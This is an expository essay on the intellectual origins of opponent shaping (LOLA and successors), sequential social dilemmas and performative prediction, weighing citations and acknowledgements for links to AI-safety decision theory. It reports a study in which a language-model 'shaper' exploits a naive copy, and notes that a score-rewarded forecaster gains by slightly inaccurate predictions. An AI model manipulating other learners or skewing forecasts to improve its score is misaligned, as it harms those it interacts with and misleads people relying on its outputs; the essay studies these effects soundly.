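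The test problem, the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, came from game theory, where Robert Axelrod's tournaments had made tit-for-tat famous. William Press and Freeman Dyson proved in 2012 that a player who remembers only one round can effectively force an opponent with a longer memory to play as if it also remembered only one, which is why five probabilities were enough for LOLA's policies. The Coin Game came from Adam Lerer and Alexander Peysakhovich, whose work Foerster's group considered closest to their own. Lerer and Peysakhovich trained one cooperative policy and one defecting policy and wrote a rule for switching between them, whereas LOLA's agents learned to reciprocate without a hand-written rule.

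Brafman and Tennenholtz's work on *learning equilibrium*, also cited, connects LOLA with the literature on program games. Each player chooses a learning algorithm before knowing exactly which game it will face. The algorithms are in equilibrium if neither player can gain by switching algorithms, and in an *efficient* learning equilibrium this holds after a reasonably short period of learning. Unlike the programs in a program game, a learning algorithm can learn about its opponent only from the opponent's play.

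The LOLA experiments with three learning rules are effectively a small test for learning equilibrium, although they prove nothing about other rules. Brafman and Tennenholtz had a proof, but their algorithm requires computing and listing all of a game's Nash equilibria, which LOLA does not.

### References and acknowledgements

None of the LOLA paper's 47 references is to decision theory from AI safety. The paper does not cite Yudkowsky, Dai or the FairBot paper. It also omits Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium*, although it cites work on learning equilibrium that he co-authored. It does cite Vincent Conitzer, but for a learning algorithm that he published with Tuomas Sandholm years before he wrote about cooperative AI.

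A missing citation is usually weak evidence, but it counts for more here because the paper surveys related work at length and explains how LOLA differs from other approaches to multi-agent learning. That survey would have been the obvious place to mention FairBot if its authors had considered it related. The reference lists of Letcher and colleagues and of a 2022 successor, COLA, also include no decision theory from AI safety.

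In their acknowledgements, Foerster's group thank eight people for "fruitful discussion". The last is Paul Christiano, whose name is misspelled. Christiano had co-written the FairBot paper, so he knew how the proof-based approach worked and where it came from. This shows that Foerster's group had access to those ideas through him, and it is better evidence of contact than exists for most machine learning papers.

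LOLA's acknowledgment of Christiano doesn't show what he and the authors discussed. Five of the six authors did the work at OpenAI, where Christiano and two others thanked in the paper, Ilya Sutskever and Bob McGrew, also worked. Christiano's own research at the time was largely about training AI systems from human feedback. He could have been thanked for a useful comment on almost any part of the project.

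Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the first person thanked in the same list, is a good comparison for Christiano. He co-wrote Metz's paper on adversarial networks, and Foerster's group cite that paper and explain what it has in common with LOLA. The acknowledgment, the citation and the shared technique all support a connection between his work and LOLA, while only the acknowledgment supports one for Christiano.

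LOLA also contains nothing that needs FairBot to explain it. Zhang and Lesser had already predicted the opponent's learning step, Metz had differentiated through a learning step, and the games and strategies were standard. The basic version of LOLA reads the other agent's parameters, much as FairBot reads its opponent's code, but uses them only to calculate a gradient. The dates and the contact make descent possible under the test set out earlier, but it is not probable, and LOLA would very likely have been the same without safety decision theory.

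### Causal influence and logical dependence

The two ideas also differ in a way that makes descent less plausible. A LOLA agent influences its opponent causally, because the opponent learns from the agent's moves and then plays differently. This is consistent with causal decision theory.

In a one-round prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy, where only logical dependence connects the two moves, functional decision theory recommends cooperating, but LOLA learns to defect. If the two agents cooperate with probabilities *x* and *y*, Agent 2's expected payoff is 1 + 2*x* − *y*, so it gains by lowering *y* at the same rate whatever *x* is. Agent 1 therefore cannot change what Agent 2 will learn, LOLA's extra term is zero, and both agents learn to defect, even if they are identical. A LOLA agent assumes that its opponent is a simpler kind of learner, even when facing another LOLA agent, whereas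 Hofstadter's superrational player assumes that the opponent reasons exactly as he does.

People who work on opponent shaping generally regard this as the right result. Zhao, Grosse and colleagues want agents to cooperate only with those who cooperate in return. Their 2022 paper, *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness*, calls unconditional cooperation, including in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, "usually a dominated strategy and thus not a desired learning outcome".

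LOLA agents can cooperate in a single round if they have some insight into each other's decisions. Hutter (2020), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied learners that can predict how the opponent will respond to them. To keep the predictions from going on forever, each agent has to ignore its opponent with some small probability, much as Oesterheld's program does. A change in one agent's policy can alter the other's move in the same round, which makes opponent shaping possible, and the agents reliably learned to cooperate.

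Hutter's agents did much worse in Chicken, where each player wants the other to give way and the worst outcome is that neither does. Each agent tried to steer the other toward its own preferred equilibrium, and sometimes neither gave way. Foerster co-authored work on similarity-based cooperation, which is much closer to safety decision theory, but only several years after LOLA.

### Repairs to LOLA

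LOLA can also fail when both agents use it. Letcher and colleagues demonstrated this with the Tandem game, in which two riders sit on a tandem bicycle facing opposite ways. They pedal with forces *x* and *y*, where a negative number means pedaling backward. Each finds it easier to pedal forward, but the bicycle moves properly only if one of them pedals backward. Their losses, which they want to keep low, are:

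*L*<sub>1</sub> = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*x*

*L*<sub>2</sub> = (*x* + *y*)² − 2*y*

Naive learners stop changing when *x* + *y* = 1, where their losses average 0. LOLA agents move away even if they start there. Each pushes harder because it assumes the other will learn to give way, but neither does. With a learning rate of 0.1, they settle at *x* + *y* = 4/3, and their losses average 4/9. Letcher's group calls this behavior "arrogant".

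The game also shows how shaping differs from logical dependence. If each rider knew that the other would choose the same force *s*, each rider's loss would be 4*s*² − 2*s*, which is lowest when *s* is 1/4. Riders who reasoned this way would do better than either kind of learner.

| Riders | *x* + *y* | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learners** | 1 | 0 |
| **LOLA agents, learning rate 0.1** | 4/3 | 4/9 |
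| **Copies that choose as one** | 1/2 | −1/4 |

Letcher's group, which did not consider copies, proposed a remedy called Stable Opponent Shaping that mixes LOLA with LookAhead. It restores the term that LOLA's inventors had dropped, and it reduces the shaping term when the two methods point in conflicting directions or the agents are near a fixed point. The group proved that the method converges to stable fixed points if the agents start near them and take small enough steps. In experiments, losses in the Tandem game averaged 0, and agents still learned tit-for-tat in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

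Many people blamed the arrogance on LOLA's false assumption that its opponent is naive. An obvious correction is to assume that the opponent is a LOLA agent, then that the opponent assumes the same of its own opponent, and so on. Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022) showed in *COLA* that this sequence need not converge. In the Tandem game with a learning rate of 1 and both forces at zero, the first four agents in the sequence take steps of 2, 6, 14 and 30.

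COLA avoids the sequence by training neural networks to find a pair of update rules that are *consistent*, meaning that each is the right response to the other. This worked well in several games. In one, a player could split $10 evenly or keep $8, and the other could reject the offer and leave both with nothing. COLA was the only method tested that reliably reached the even split, when the agents assumed large learning steps. But Willi and colleagues proved that consistent agents can still fail in the Tandem game, because an agent that knows exactly how the other will learn may still try to coerce it.

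COLA's method follows directly from LOLA and from work on games between gradient learners. Johannes Treutlein, a coauthor of COLA, thanks the Center on Long-Term Risk for its support, so this line of research received money from the safety community. But that funding, like Shane Legg's grant from MIRI, is not evidence about where the ideas came from.

Zhao and colleagues found a different weakness. LOLA may make very different updates to two neural networks that behave identically but have different parameters. Even in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, LOLA agents often learned to defect when their policies were neural networks instead of five probabilities. The problem is worse if an agent has to guess its opponent's parameters, because many different guesses fit the same behavior. The proposed solution, POLA, penalizes changes in an agent's behavior instead of its parameters. In its ideal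 form, POLA gives equivalent updates to agents that behave identically. That form usually requires too much computation, but approximations to it learned reciprocity more reliably than LOLA did.

Other researchers gave up predicting the opponent's gradient. In Model-Free Opponent Shaping (M-FOS), which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2022, an agent plays many games in a row against an opponent that learns between them, and tries to maximize its total reward over the series. Without knowing how the opponent learns, the agent can discover by trial and error that accepting a lower reward in an early game leads to higher rewards later.

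Aghajohari, Duque and colleagues (2024), in *LOQA*, found an approach that needs less computation. They assume that the opponent favors the actions it expects to bring the highest rewards. If an agent responds to defection by defecting, it lowers the reward its opponent can expect from defecting, so the opponent defects less. This requires no calculation of anyone's learning steps. In a small version of the Coin Game, LOQA agents earned an average reward of about 0.3 against each other, compared with 0.35 for agents that always cooperate. They lost only 0.05 on average against an agent that always defects. Training took two hours, compared with eight for POLA.

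### Why shaping leads to cooperation

For some time it was unclear why LOLA agents, which are selfish, cooperate instead of trying to exploit each other. Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues explain this in *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients* (2024), using another of Press and Dyson's results, that a player in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can extort the other player.

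An extortionist ensures that its gain over mutual defection is a fixed multiple of its opponent's gain. Suppose the multiple is three and the payoffs are Howard's. If the opponent always cooperates, the extortionist cooperates five times in seven. It averages about 2.29, which is 1.29 more than it would get from mutual defection. The opponent averages about 1.43, a gain of 0.43. The opponent gets a bad deal, but it would do worse by defecting, so a naive learner learns to cooperate.

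Meulemans and colleagues found that learning-aware agents, which take others' learning into account, learn to extort naive learners. When two learning-aware agents meet, each faces an extortionist and does best by cooperating more, so both policies drift from extortion to cooperation. Both kinds of opponent are necessary for this shift. Without naive learners to train against, a group of learning-aware agents could not escape mutual defection.

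LOLA happens to combine the two. A LOLA agent models its opponent as a naive learner that starts from the opponent's current policy. With only a few steps of look-ahead, the modeled opponent still resembles another LOLA agent, and the two agents cooperate. With many steps, the modeled opponent has become an ordinary naive learner, and both agents try extortion and get low payoffs. In one test, a LOLA policy trained with twenty steps of look-ahead extorted a new naive learner.

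The paper also introduces a training method that doesn't require access to the other agent's parameters. Real learners usually update their policies after a batch of games, so any single game has only a small effect on what they learn. The new method adds up these effects across the batch, whereas an agent that looks at each game separately misses them. Agents trained this way cooperated with each other in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but those trained with M-FOS's update rule on the same kind of neural network defected. The new agents also did well in a simplified version of Cleanup, a game in which agents can harvest apples only if someone spends time cleaning a river. Cleanup is one of the sequential social dilemmas that grew out of work by Joel Leibo and colleagues.

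### Language models

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) have since applied opponent shaping to language models. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* adapted the model-free approach to a version of Gemma 2 with only two billion parameters. Two copies of the model played twenty-round games, producing one letter for each move. The naive copy learned after every game and had the previous round's moves in its prompt. The shaper learned only after five games, and its prompt also included a running count of each outcome.

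Two naive copies learned to defect and earned 1 point per round each. When a shaper replaced one of them, the shaper averaged 3.96 points and the naive copy 0.10. The shaper began by cooperating often enough to keep its opponent cooperating, then gradually stopped. By the end, the naive copy earned far less than the 1 point it could have guaranteed itself by always defecting. No extortion strategy of Press and Dyson's kind could do as well, because an extortionist has to leave its opponent a reason to cooperate.

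Shaping also helped both players when their interests were closer. In the Stag Hunt, players do best if both hunt a stag, but hunting a hare is safer. Pairs of naive learners ended up hunting hares in 90 percent of runs and averaged a reward of 1.30, but when a shaper played a naive learner, both averaged 3.96. A selfish shaper will still exploit its opponent if it can. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Garcia Segura and colleagues obtained mutual cooperation only by changing the shaper's rewards so that it preferred that outcome.

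The model was tiny by current standards, and the players could not talk to each other. Much larger models might be harder to exploit, or better at exploiting others. But the basic vulnerability arises whenever a system learns from interactions with someone who benefits from what it learns, even if the system cannot reason.

### Adversarial risk analysis

Some work that looks like opponent shaping has a different origin. *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2019) takes its approach from adversarial risk analysis, which advises one decision-maker facing an intelligent opponent. It rests on a Bayesian treatment of games that Joseph Kadane and Patrick Larkey, and separately Howard Raiffa, put forward in 1982. The decision-maker assigns probabilities to what her opponent might do and maximizes her own expected utility, rather than assuming that everyone will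 play an equilibrium.

Gallego and colleagues built this into a standard learning algorithm. Their agent estimates how good each of its actions would be against each of the opponent's, then averages these estimates over its current forecast of what the opponent will do. The forecast can come from how often the opponent has chosen each action, or from a model in which the opponent is also forecasting the agent's actions. In one of their examples, a fighter pilot has to anticipate an enemy pilot who may be anticipating her missile launches.

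This agent predicts its opponent but does not try to change what the opponent learns, so it is closer to Zhang and Lesser's method than to LOLA. Gallego's group knew of LOLA and criticized it for requiring the opponent's parameters, or at least an estimate of them. They describe their approach as "decision-theoretic", but the decision theory is Kadane, Larkey and Raiffa's, which predates LessWrong by 27 years.

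## Sequential social dilemmas: their sources in social science

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where LOLA's inventors tested their agents, cooperating takes a single move. Outside such games it usually takes skill. A fishing village that wants to preserve its fish stock, for example, has to work out who may fish where and how to stop cheats. *Sequential social dilemmas* are games meant to model this. They last many steps, and an agent has to learn how to cooperate or defect as well as which to do.

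Researchers at DeepMind introduced the idea of sequential social dilemmas in 2017. The idea's documented sources are in social science, biology and earlier research on learning agents. The only sign of a link to decision theory from AI safety is a name in the acknowledgements.

### The definition

Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, start from ordinary two-player games with four payoffs. *R* is the reward for mutual cooperation and *P* the punishment for mutual defection. *T* is the temptation payoff for defecting against a cooperator, who then gets the sucker's payoff, *S*. The game is a social dilemma if:

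1. *R* > *P*, so mutual cooperation is better than mutual defection.
2. *R* > *S*, so mutual cooperation is better than being exploited.
3. 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so mutual cooperation is better than taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. *T* > *R* (greed), or *P* > *S* (fear), or both.

Their version of the Prisoner's Dilemma has *R* = 3, *S* = 0, *T* = 4 and *P* = 1. It passes the first three tests, because 3 > 1, 3 > 0 and 6 > 4. It also gives players both motives for defecting, since 4 > 3 and 1 > 0. Two other well-known games each give players only one of these motives.

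| | *R* | *S* | *T* | *P* | Greed | Fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's Dilemma** | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| **Chicken** | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Yes | No |
| **Stag Hunt** | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | No | Yes |

The next step is to replace single moves with policies. A *Markov game* has a set of states, such as the possible positions of players and objects on a map. At each step, every player sees part of the current state and picks an action. The players then receive rewards, and the game moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and everyone's actions. As before, *V*<sub>1</sub> is Player 1's expected total reward, written here as a function of the players' policies, *π*<sub>1</sub> and *π*<sub>2</sub>.

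Suppose that one set of policies counts as cooperative and a separate set as defecting. Pick a policy *π<sup>C</sup>* from the first and *π<sup>D</sup>* from the second. The four payoffs are then:

*R* = *V*<sub>1</sub>(*π<sup>C</sup>*, *π<sup>C</sup>*), *P* = *V*<sub>1</sub>(*π<sup>D</sup>*, *π<sup>D</sup>*), *S* = *V*<sub>1</sub>(*π<sup>C</sup>*, *π<sup>D</sup>*), *T* = *V*<sub>1</sub>(*π<sup>D</sup>*, *π<sup>C</sup>*)

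A Markov game with more than one state is a sequential social dilemma if these payoffs satisfy the four inequalities from at least one starting state.

The definition depends on which policies count as cooperative, and most real behavior falls somewhere between cooperation and defection. Leibo's group therefore chooses a measure, such as how aggressive a policy is, and sets two cutoffs. Policies between the cutoffs count as neither cooperative nor defecting.

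Nobody can read the four payoffs off the rules of a complicated game, so the researchers estimate them by experiment:

1. They train some agents in conditions that produce peaceful behavior and others in conditions that produce aggression.
2. They draw a trained policy for each player, let the two play one episode, and record the rewards under the matching combination, such as cooperator against defector.
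3. They repeat this until the average for each combination settles down.

### Gathering and Wolfpack

In Gathering, two players collect apples on a small map, earning a reward of 1 for each. A picked apple grows back after a delay. Each player can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is out of the game for a while. Hits earn no reward, but removing the other player leaves the shooter alone with the apples. Leibo and colleagues varied how fast apples grew back and how long a removed player stayed out; they call the latter the cost of conflict. After 40 million steps of training, they measured how often the agents fired.

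Agents fired more when apples were scarcer or the time-out was longer. Most of the settings that turned out to be social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Mutual defection was better than cooperating with a defector, because two aggressive players take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples.

In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one of them touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, and each gets more if both are close. The researchers varied that distance and the size of the group bonus, and counted the wolves present at each capture. Increasing either led to more joint captures. To cooperate, the wolves either met first and hunted together, or one found the prey and waited for the other. Depending on the settings, the estimated payoffs matched the Prisoner's Dilemma, Chicken or the Stag Hunt.

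Giving the agents larger neural networks made them defect more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, because a larger network helps with whichever behavior is harder to learn. In Gathering, defecting is harder because it requires hitting a moving rival, while picking apples hardly requires noticing the rival. Cooperating is harder in Wolfpack, since a pair of wolves has to coordinate and a lone wolf can ignore its partner. Both games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, so someone looking only at the payoffs would not expect this difference.

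In both games, agents also defected more when they gave more weight to future rewards, and less when they learned from a larger store of past experience. The first effect makes sense in Gathering because shooting a rival benefits the shooter only later.

The network result depends partly on how the researchers measured cooperation. An agent that never learns to aim gains nothing by firing, so it stops and counts as a cooperator, even if it might have kept firing with better aim. The comparison also covered only two network sizes. Still, how hard a behavior is to learn does seem to affect whether agents adopt it, and a payoff table leaves that out.

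*Deepmind discovers the prisoners dilemma* (2017), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, objected that the outcome obviously depends on the game: "I am surprised that they are surprised." The blogger also recalled having done the same experiment with a master's student. The post mixes up the two results, which makes it less reliable, but if the recollection is accurate, the experiment was easy enough to think of independently.

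### Rapoport, Schelling and learning agents

Leibo and colleagues name a source for almost everything in their 2017 paper. They cite Rapoport for the idea that social dilemmas set individual rationality against collective rationality. They take their version of the inequalities from Michael Macy and Andreas Flache, who in 2002 published a study of how simple learners behave in such dilemmas. Axelrod's books and articles are among their sources on reciprocity and on how groups enforce norms. They also point out that several examples in Thomas Schelling's *Micromotives and Macrobehavior* (1978), including the opening one about where people sit in a lecture hall, can be seen as dilemmas that extend over time.

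The methods come from computer science. Michael Littman proposed Markov games as a framework for learning agents in 1994. Tuomas Sandholm and Robert Crites had trained such agents on the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by 1996, thirteen years before LessWrong opened. The method of estimating a payoff table by simulation dates from the early 2000s. The main contribution of Leibo's group was to combine these methods and add deep neural networks, which let agents learn policies from what they see on a map.

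Howard's article on self-recognizing programs also began with Rapoport's work, specifically his argument for cooperating. Leibo and colleagues took only Rapoport's statement of the problem, which isn't enough to give the two works a common ancestor.

None of the paper's 51 references is to decision theory from AI safety. The paper also doesn't cite Hofstadter, Howard or Tennenholtz, whose older work both traditions might have drawn on. It does cite articles on the evolution of cooperation, the psychology of trust, and dopamine and habit in the brain.

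The research also had a different purpose. In *Understanding Agent Cooperation*, DeepMind's announcement of the work, Leibo, Lanctot and colleagues (2017) hoped it would help people understand and control complex systems such as the economy and traffic. Leibo has a doctorate in computational neuroscience from MIT, according to *Multiagent Artificial General Intelligence*, a seminar announcement from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development. The announcement describes his research program as "reverse engineering human cooperation".

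### The thanks to Toby Ord

Leibo and colleagues thank three people for "fruitful discussions in the lead-up to this work". One is Toby Ord, a moral philosopher who was then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford.

Ord was well placed to pass on decision theory from AI safety. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Annual Review 2016* reports weekly meetings and monthly seminars with DeepMind on technical AI safety. Ten members of MIRI came to Oxford that May for a week-long workshop. One of the institute's researchers had been working with Soares on "Cheating Death in Damascus", a paper about functional decision theory, and Wei Dai attended a workshop the institute organized in December. Ideas from MIRI could easily have reached DeepMind this way.

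But the review doesn't link Ord to any of that work. It describes him as writing about the atomic bomb and the Fermi paradox, preparing a book on existential risk, and advising a British government department. His undated author page, Google Play's *Toby Ord*, lists DeepMind among the organizations he has advised but doesn't specify the topic.

Another, much simpler reason to talk to him about cooperation among several agents is that he had published an extension of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in 2002. *Exploitation and peacekeeping*, by Ord and Blair, lets each player see how all the others have treated one another, which makes new strategies possible. "Vulture" exploits any player it has seen put up with exploitation, and "Police" punishes players who attack peaceful ones. In one simulation, 50 bullies entered a population of 500 unconditional cooperators and 500 tit-for-tat players,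 and multiplied at the cooperators' expense. When Police replaced tit-for-tat, the bullies died out within 40 generations.

Ord and Blair built on Axelrod, as Leibo's group did, and published their paper seven years before LessWrong opened. It is much closer to the subject of the 2017 paper than anything in safety decision theory. It is unknown whether the discussions were about Ord and Blair's paper.

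The acknowledgement therefore proves contact, and the phrase "in the lead-up" places it early enough to have influenced the paper, but neither shows what Ord contributed. The connection through DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg, whose early work MIRI had helped fund, is similarly weak. He co-wrote the paper on the learning algorithm that the agents use, but that algorithm has nothing to do with logical dependence. Descent is possible given the dates and the access, but improbable, and the paper would very likely have been the same if safety decision theory had never existed.

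### Independent learners and copies

The problem also differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma between copies. Each agent in Gathering is what LOLA's inventors call a naive learner. Leibo and colleagues state that the agents "do no recursive reasoning about one another's learning", and regard this as a limit on the agents' rationality that other methods could remove.

Each agent in Gathering only learns which actions have tended to bring it rewards, so it can't reason as a functional decision theorist does when facing a copy. The two agents have the same kind of network and the same learning rule, but neither uses that fact.

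The researchers distinguish the prescriptive question of what each agent should do from the descriptive question of what happens when agents follow a given learning rule, and they study the descriptive one. They suggest that their model covers only the part of cooperation that arises "by habit" and not from deliberation. Decision theory is about deliberation, so the two projects have less in common than their shared vocabulary of cooperation and defection suggests.

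### Fisheries and the tragedy of the commons

The next paper drew on social science even more clearly. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) studied resources such as fisheries and pastures, which anyone can use and which overuse can deplete. Garrett Hardin had argued in 1968 that selfish users would ruin such resources. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom documented many communities that avoided this. Later, Marco Janssen, Ostrom and others had people play a kind of video game in which they harvested a shared resource in real time. Perolat and colleagues put learning agents into a very similar game.

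Twelve agents collect apples, which grow back faster when there are more apples nearby and never grow back once a patch is empty. An agent can also use a beam to remove another for 25 steps. Training went through three phases:

- *Naivety*: at first the agents wandered at random, and the apples stayed plentiful.
- *Tragedy*: after about 900 episodes, they had become so good at harvesting that they stripped the map. At the low point, they collected less than half as many apples as when they had moved at random.
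- *Maturity*: after about 1,500 episodes, they had begun to shoot each other over the remaining apples. With fewer agents harvesting at any time, the apples recovered, and total harvests slightly passed their original level.

So the agents escaped the tragedy by fighting. Without the beam, they harvested much less sustainably. When only one agent had a beam, it took over a territory, kept the others out and harvested carefully inside it. Territories had also appeared in experiments with human players, and lobster fishers divide up the sea in a similar way. On maps where walls made a territory easier to defend, the agents' rewards became more unequal.

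A two-by-two payoff table can't represent a game with twelve players, so Perolat and colleagues instead used a diagram that Schelling published in 1973. It plots what a player gets from each of two choices against the number of others who choose one of them. Late in training, using the beam was better for an agent whatever the others did, but the group would have done best if seven of the twelve had refrained. The paper's 38 references are to work in economics, political science, biology and machine learning, and none is to safety decision theory.

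### Guilt and envy

Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, turned Schelling's diagram into a definition for any number of players. Let *R<sub>c</sub>*(*l*) and *R<sub>d</sub>*(*l*) be the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors when there are *l* cooperators. A game with *N* players is a sequential social dilemma if *R<sub>c</sub>*(*N*) is greater than both *R<sub>d</sub>*(0) and *R<sub>c</sub>*(0), and if defectors do better than cooperators when cooperators are few (fear), when they are many (greed), or in both cases.

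They then asked what would make selfish learners cooperate, and borrowed an answer from behavioral economics. Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt had proposed in 1999 that people dislike unequal outcomes. In their model, a player who earns *r<sub>i</sub>* has the utility

*U<sub>i</sub>* = *r<sub>i</sub>* − *α* × (average amount by which others are ahead) − *β* × (average amount by which others are behind)

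*α* measures something like envy, and *β* something like guilt. With Howard's payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, defecting against a cooperator is worth 3 − 3*β* instead of 3, while cooperating is still worth 2. If *β* is above one third, a player who expects the other to cooperate will also cooperate. Mutual defection remains an equilibrium, because a lone cooperator gets 0 instead of 1 and also feels envy.

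A guilty player changes what it wants and then chooses in the ordinary way. Safety decision theory has a different remedy, in which a functional agent facing its copy keeps its payoffs but changes how it imagines the alternatives.

In a game with many steps, rewards arrive at different times, so Hughes and colleagues compare running totals in which older rewards gradually fade. They tested groups of five agents. Guilt worked well in Cleanup, where the apples depend on someone cleaning the river, but envy didn't help. With guilt, two of the five agents regularly cleaned, and the group earned far more than ordinary learners. Envy worked better in Harvest, a version of Perolat's game in which agents fine each other, and a single envious agent could restrain the other four. The fines were very wasteful, because each one reduced its target's reward by the value of 50 apples.

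The extra feelings seem to work by warning agents early. Overharvesting brings an immediate reward but does its damage later, so agents struggle to connect the damage to its cause, whereas guilt and envy appear immediately. When the researchers delayed these signals, the benefit disappeared. Agents that felt guilt were also easy to exploit, so nearly all agents had to feel it for cooperation to last.

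One later proposal sounds more like Hofstadter. In *Inducing Cooperative behaviour in Sequential-Social dilemmas through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Badjatiya, Sarkar and colleagues (2020) argue that if two agents usually make the same move, they will learn to prefer cooperating. Rapoport's old argument also compares mutual cooperation with mutual defection, but the reason for ignoring the other two outcomes is different here and doesn't require the agents to reason alike. Each agent evaluates the present pair of moves as if it will repeat for a random number of steps. An exploited agent therefore expects more exploitation and quickly starts to defect, so exploiting it is no longer worthwhile. The researchers, most of them at the software company Adobe, trace the problem to Hardin, Ostrom, Macy and Flache, and Sandholm and Crites, much as DeepMind's researchers had.

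### Melting Pot and SocialJax

Agents that cooperate with the partners they trained with may fail to cooperate with strangers. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of test games released in 2021 and expanded in 2022, measures how well trained agents do with partners they have never met. In a talk for the Cooperative AI Foundation (2022), Leibo presented Melting Pot as a way to find out which abilities and motives human cooperation requires, so that researchers can build them into AI systems. Janssen, whose experiments had inspired the apple game, also took part in the event.

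By then the two communities were meeting regularly. Leibo also co-wrote the agenda *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, and Jesse Clifton of the Center on Long-Term Risk co-wrote the report on a 2023 Melting Pot contest. This contact came too late to affect the origin of the idea.

Melting Pot is slow to run. In *SocialJax* (2025), Guo, Shi and colleagues, including Leibo, rebuilt nine games of this kind to run on graphics processors. They estimate that a billion steps of the simplest game take about 3 hours, compared with 150 hours or more using Melting Pot's public code.

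Their results show that ordinary selfish learners still fail. The remedy they tested most systematically is sharing rewards among agents. In the table, "half-shared" means that a reward to another player is worth half as much to an agent as its own. The numbers are average returns.

| | Own rewards only | Half-shared | Fully shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coins** | 39 | 162 | 164 |
| **Harvest (open map)** | 67 | 283 | 420 |
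| **Clean Up** | 0 | 1,780 | 970 |
| **Gift Refinement** | 105 | 299 | 505 |

Every game needed some sharing, but more sharing did not always improve results. In Clean Up, seven selfish agents earned nothing because none of them cleaned the river. Agents that shared everything did worse than those that shared half, although results varied a lot between runs. Guo and colleagues suggest that with full sharing, an agent can't tell which of its own actions helped and can also free-ride on the others' work.

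SocialJax also includes something close to a test with copies. In one version of the training, all the agents run a single network, and in another each has its own. The learning curves were essentially identical, so running the same program did not make selfish agents more cooperative. The copies see different parts of the map, so their situations aren't identical, but the main reason is probably that the learning rule credits each agent's action only with the reward that agent receives. It doesn't account for what would happen if the shared network sent everyone to clean the river.

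All the methods in SocialJax are forms of reinforcement learning, and none uses a language model. Garcia Segura and colleagues had language models play repeated matrix games. These games have only one state, so they aren't sequential social dilemmas under Leibo's definition, and we can't infer from them how a language model would do in Clean Up. If the result on network size carries over to language models, more capable models would cooperate more in games where cooperating takes more skill than defecting, and defect more in games where defecting takes more skill.

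## Performative prediction: its sources in economics and statistics

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts when someone acts on it. If a bank's model rates a loan applicant as a bad risk, the bank charges her more interest, which makes her more likely to default. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021) call such forecasts "performative" and work out how to learn from data that one's own model has influenced.

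The evidence suggests that research on performative prediction and AI safety research on systems whose answers change the world began separately and merged in 2023. "Performative Prediction" was first presented in 2020, when AI safety researchers had already been writing about such systems for years, so the dates don't rule out descent.

### Stable and optimal models

Machine learning usually assumes that the data come from a fixed source, whatever model one fits to them. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed source with a *distribution map*, *D*. For each model *θ*, which is a list of adjustable numbers, *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of data that results from deploying that model. If *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) is the model's loss on a data point *z*, its *performative risk* is:

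*PR*(*θ*) = the average of *ℓ*(*z*; *θ*) over data *z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

The model appears twice here, because it determines both the forecasts and the data that test them. That leaves two reasonable things to aim for:

- A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk.
- A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best fit to the data that its own deployment produces. Anyone who deploys it, collects new data and retrains will get the same model back.

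A biased coin shows the difference. Each toss comes with a visible mark *x*, either +1 or −1. The model forecasts heads with probability 1/2 + *θx*, but the true probability is 1/2 + *μx* + *εθx*, where *μ* is the coin's own bias and *ε* is the strength of the forecast's influence. The loss is squared error.

1. If someone deploys *θ*, the best fit to the resulting data is *μ* + *εθ*.
2. A stable model is its own best fit, so *θ* = *μ* + *εθ*. The solution is *μ*/(1 − *ε*).
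3. The performative risk works out at 1/4 − 2*μθ* + (1 − 2*ε*)*θ*², which is lowest when *θ* is *μ*/(1 − 2*ε*).

Let *μ* be 0.2 and *ε* be 0.1. The table gives the results for tosses marked +1.

| | *θ* | Forecast of heads | True probability | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fitted before any forecast** | 0.2 | 70% | 72% | 0.2020 |
| **Stable** | 0.222 | 72.2% | 72.2% | 0.2006 |
| **Optimal** | 0.25 | 75% | 72.5% | 0.2000 |

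The stable model predicts the coin's bias exactly. The optimal model overstates the bias but has a lower loss, because overstating it makes the coin more biased and so easier to predict. A forecaster rewarded only for a good score therefore has a reason to make slightly inaccurate predictions.

### When retraining settles down

Companies usually deal with shifting data by retraining their models every so often. This works well with the coin. The successive values of *θ* are 0.2, 0.22, 0.222 and so on, and each round removes nine tenths of the remaining distance to the stable point.

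For the general case, Perdomo and colleagues need three numbers. The first, *ε*, now limits how far the data can shift for a given change in the model. The loss must curve upward at a rate of at least *γ* as the model moves away from the best fit, and *β* limits how fast the slope of the loss can change. Retraining then converges to a single stable model if

*ε* < *γ*/*β*.

Every stable model also lies within 2*L<sub>z</sub>ε*/*γ* of every optimal one, where *L<sub>z</sub>* limits how fast the loss changes as the data change. If forecasts have little influence, a company can therefore reach a nearly optimal model by retraining, without learning the distribution map.

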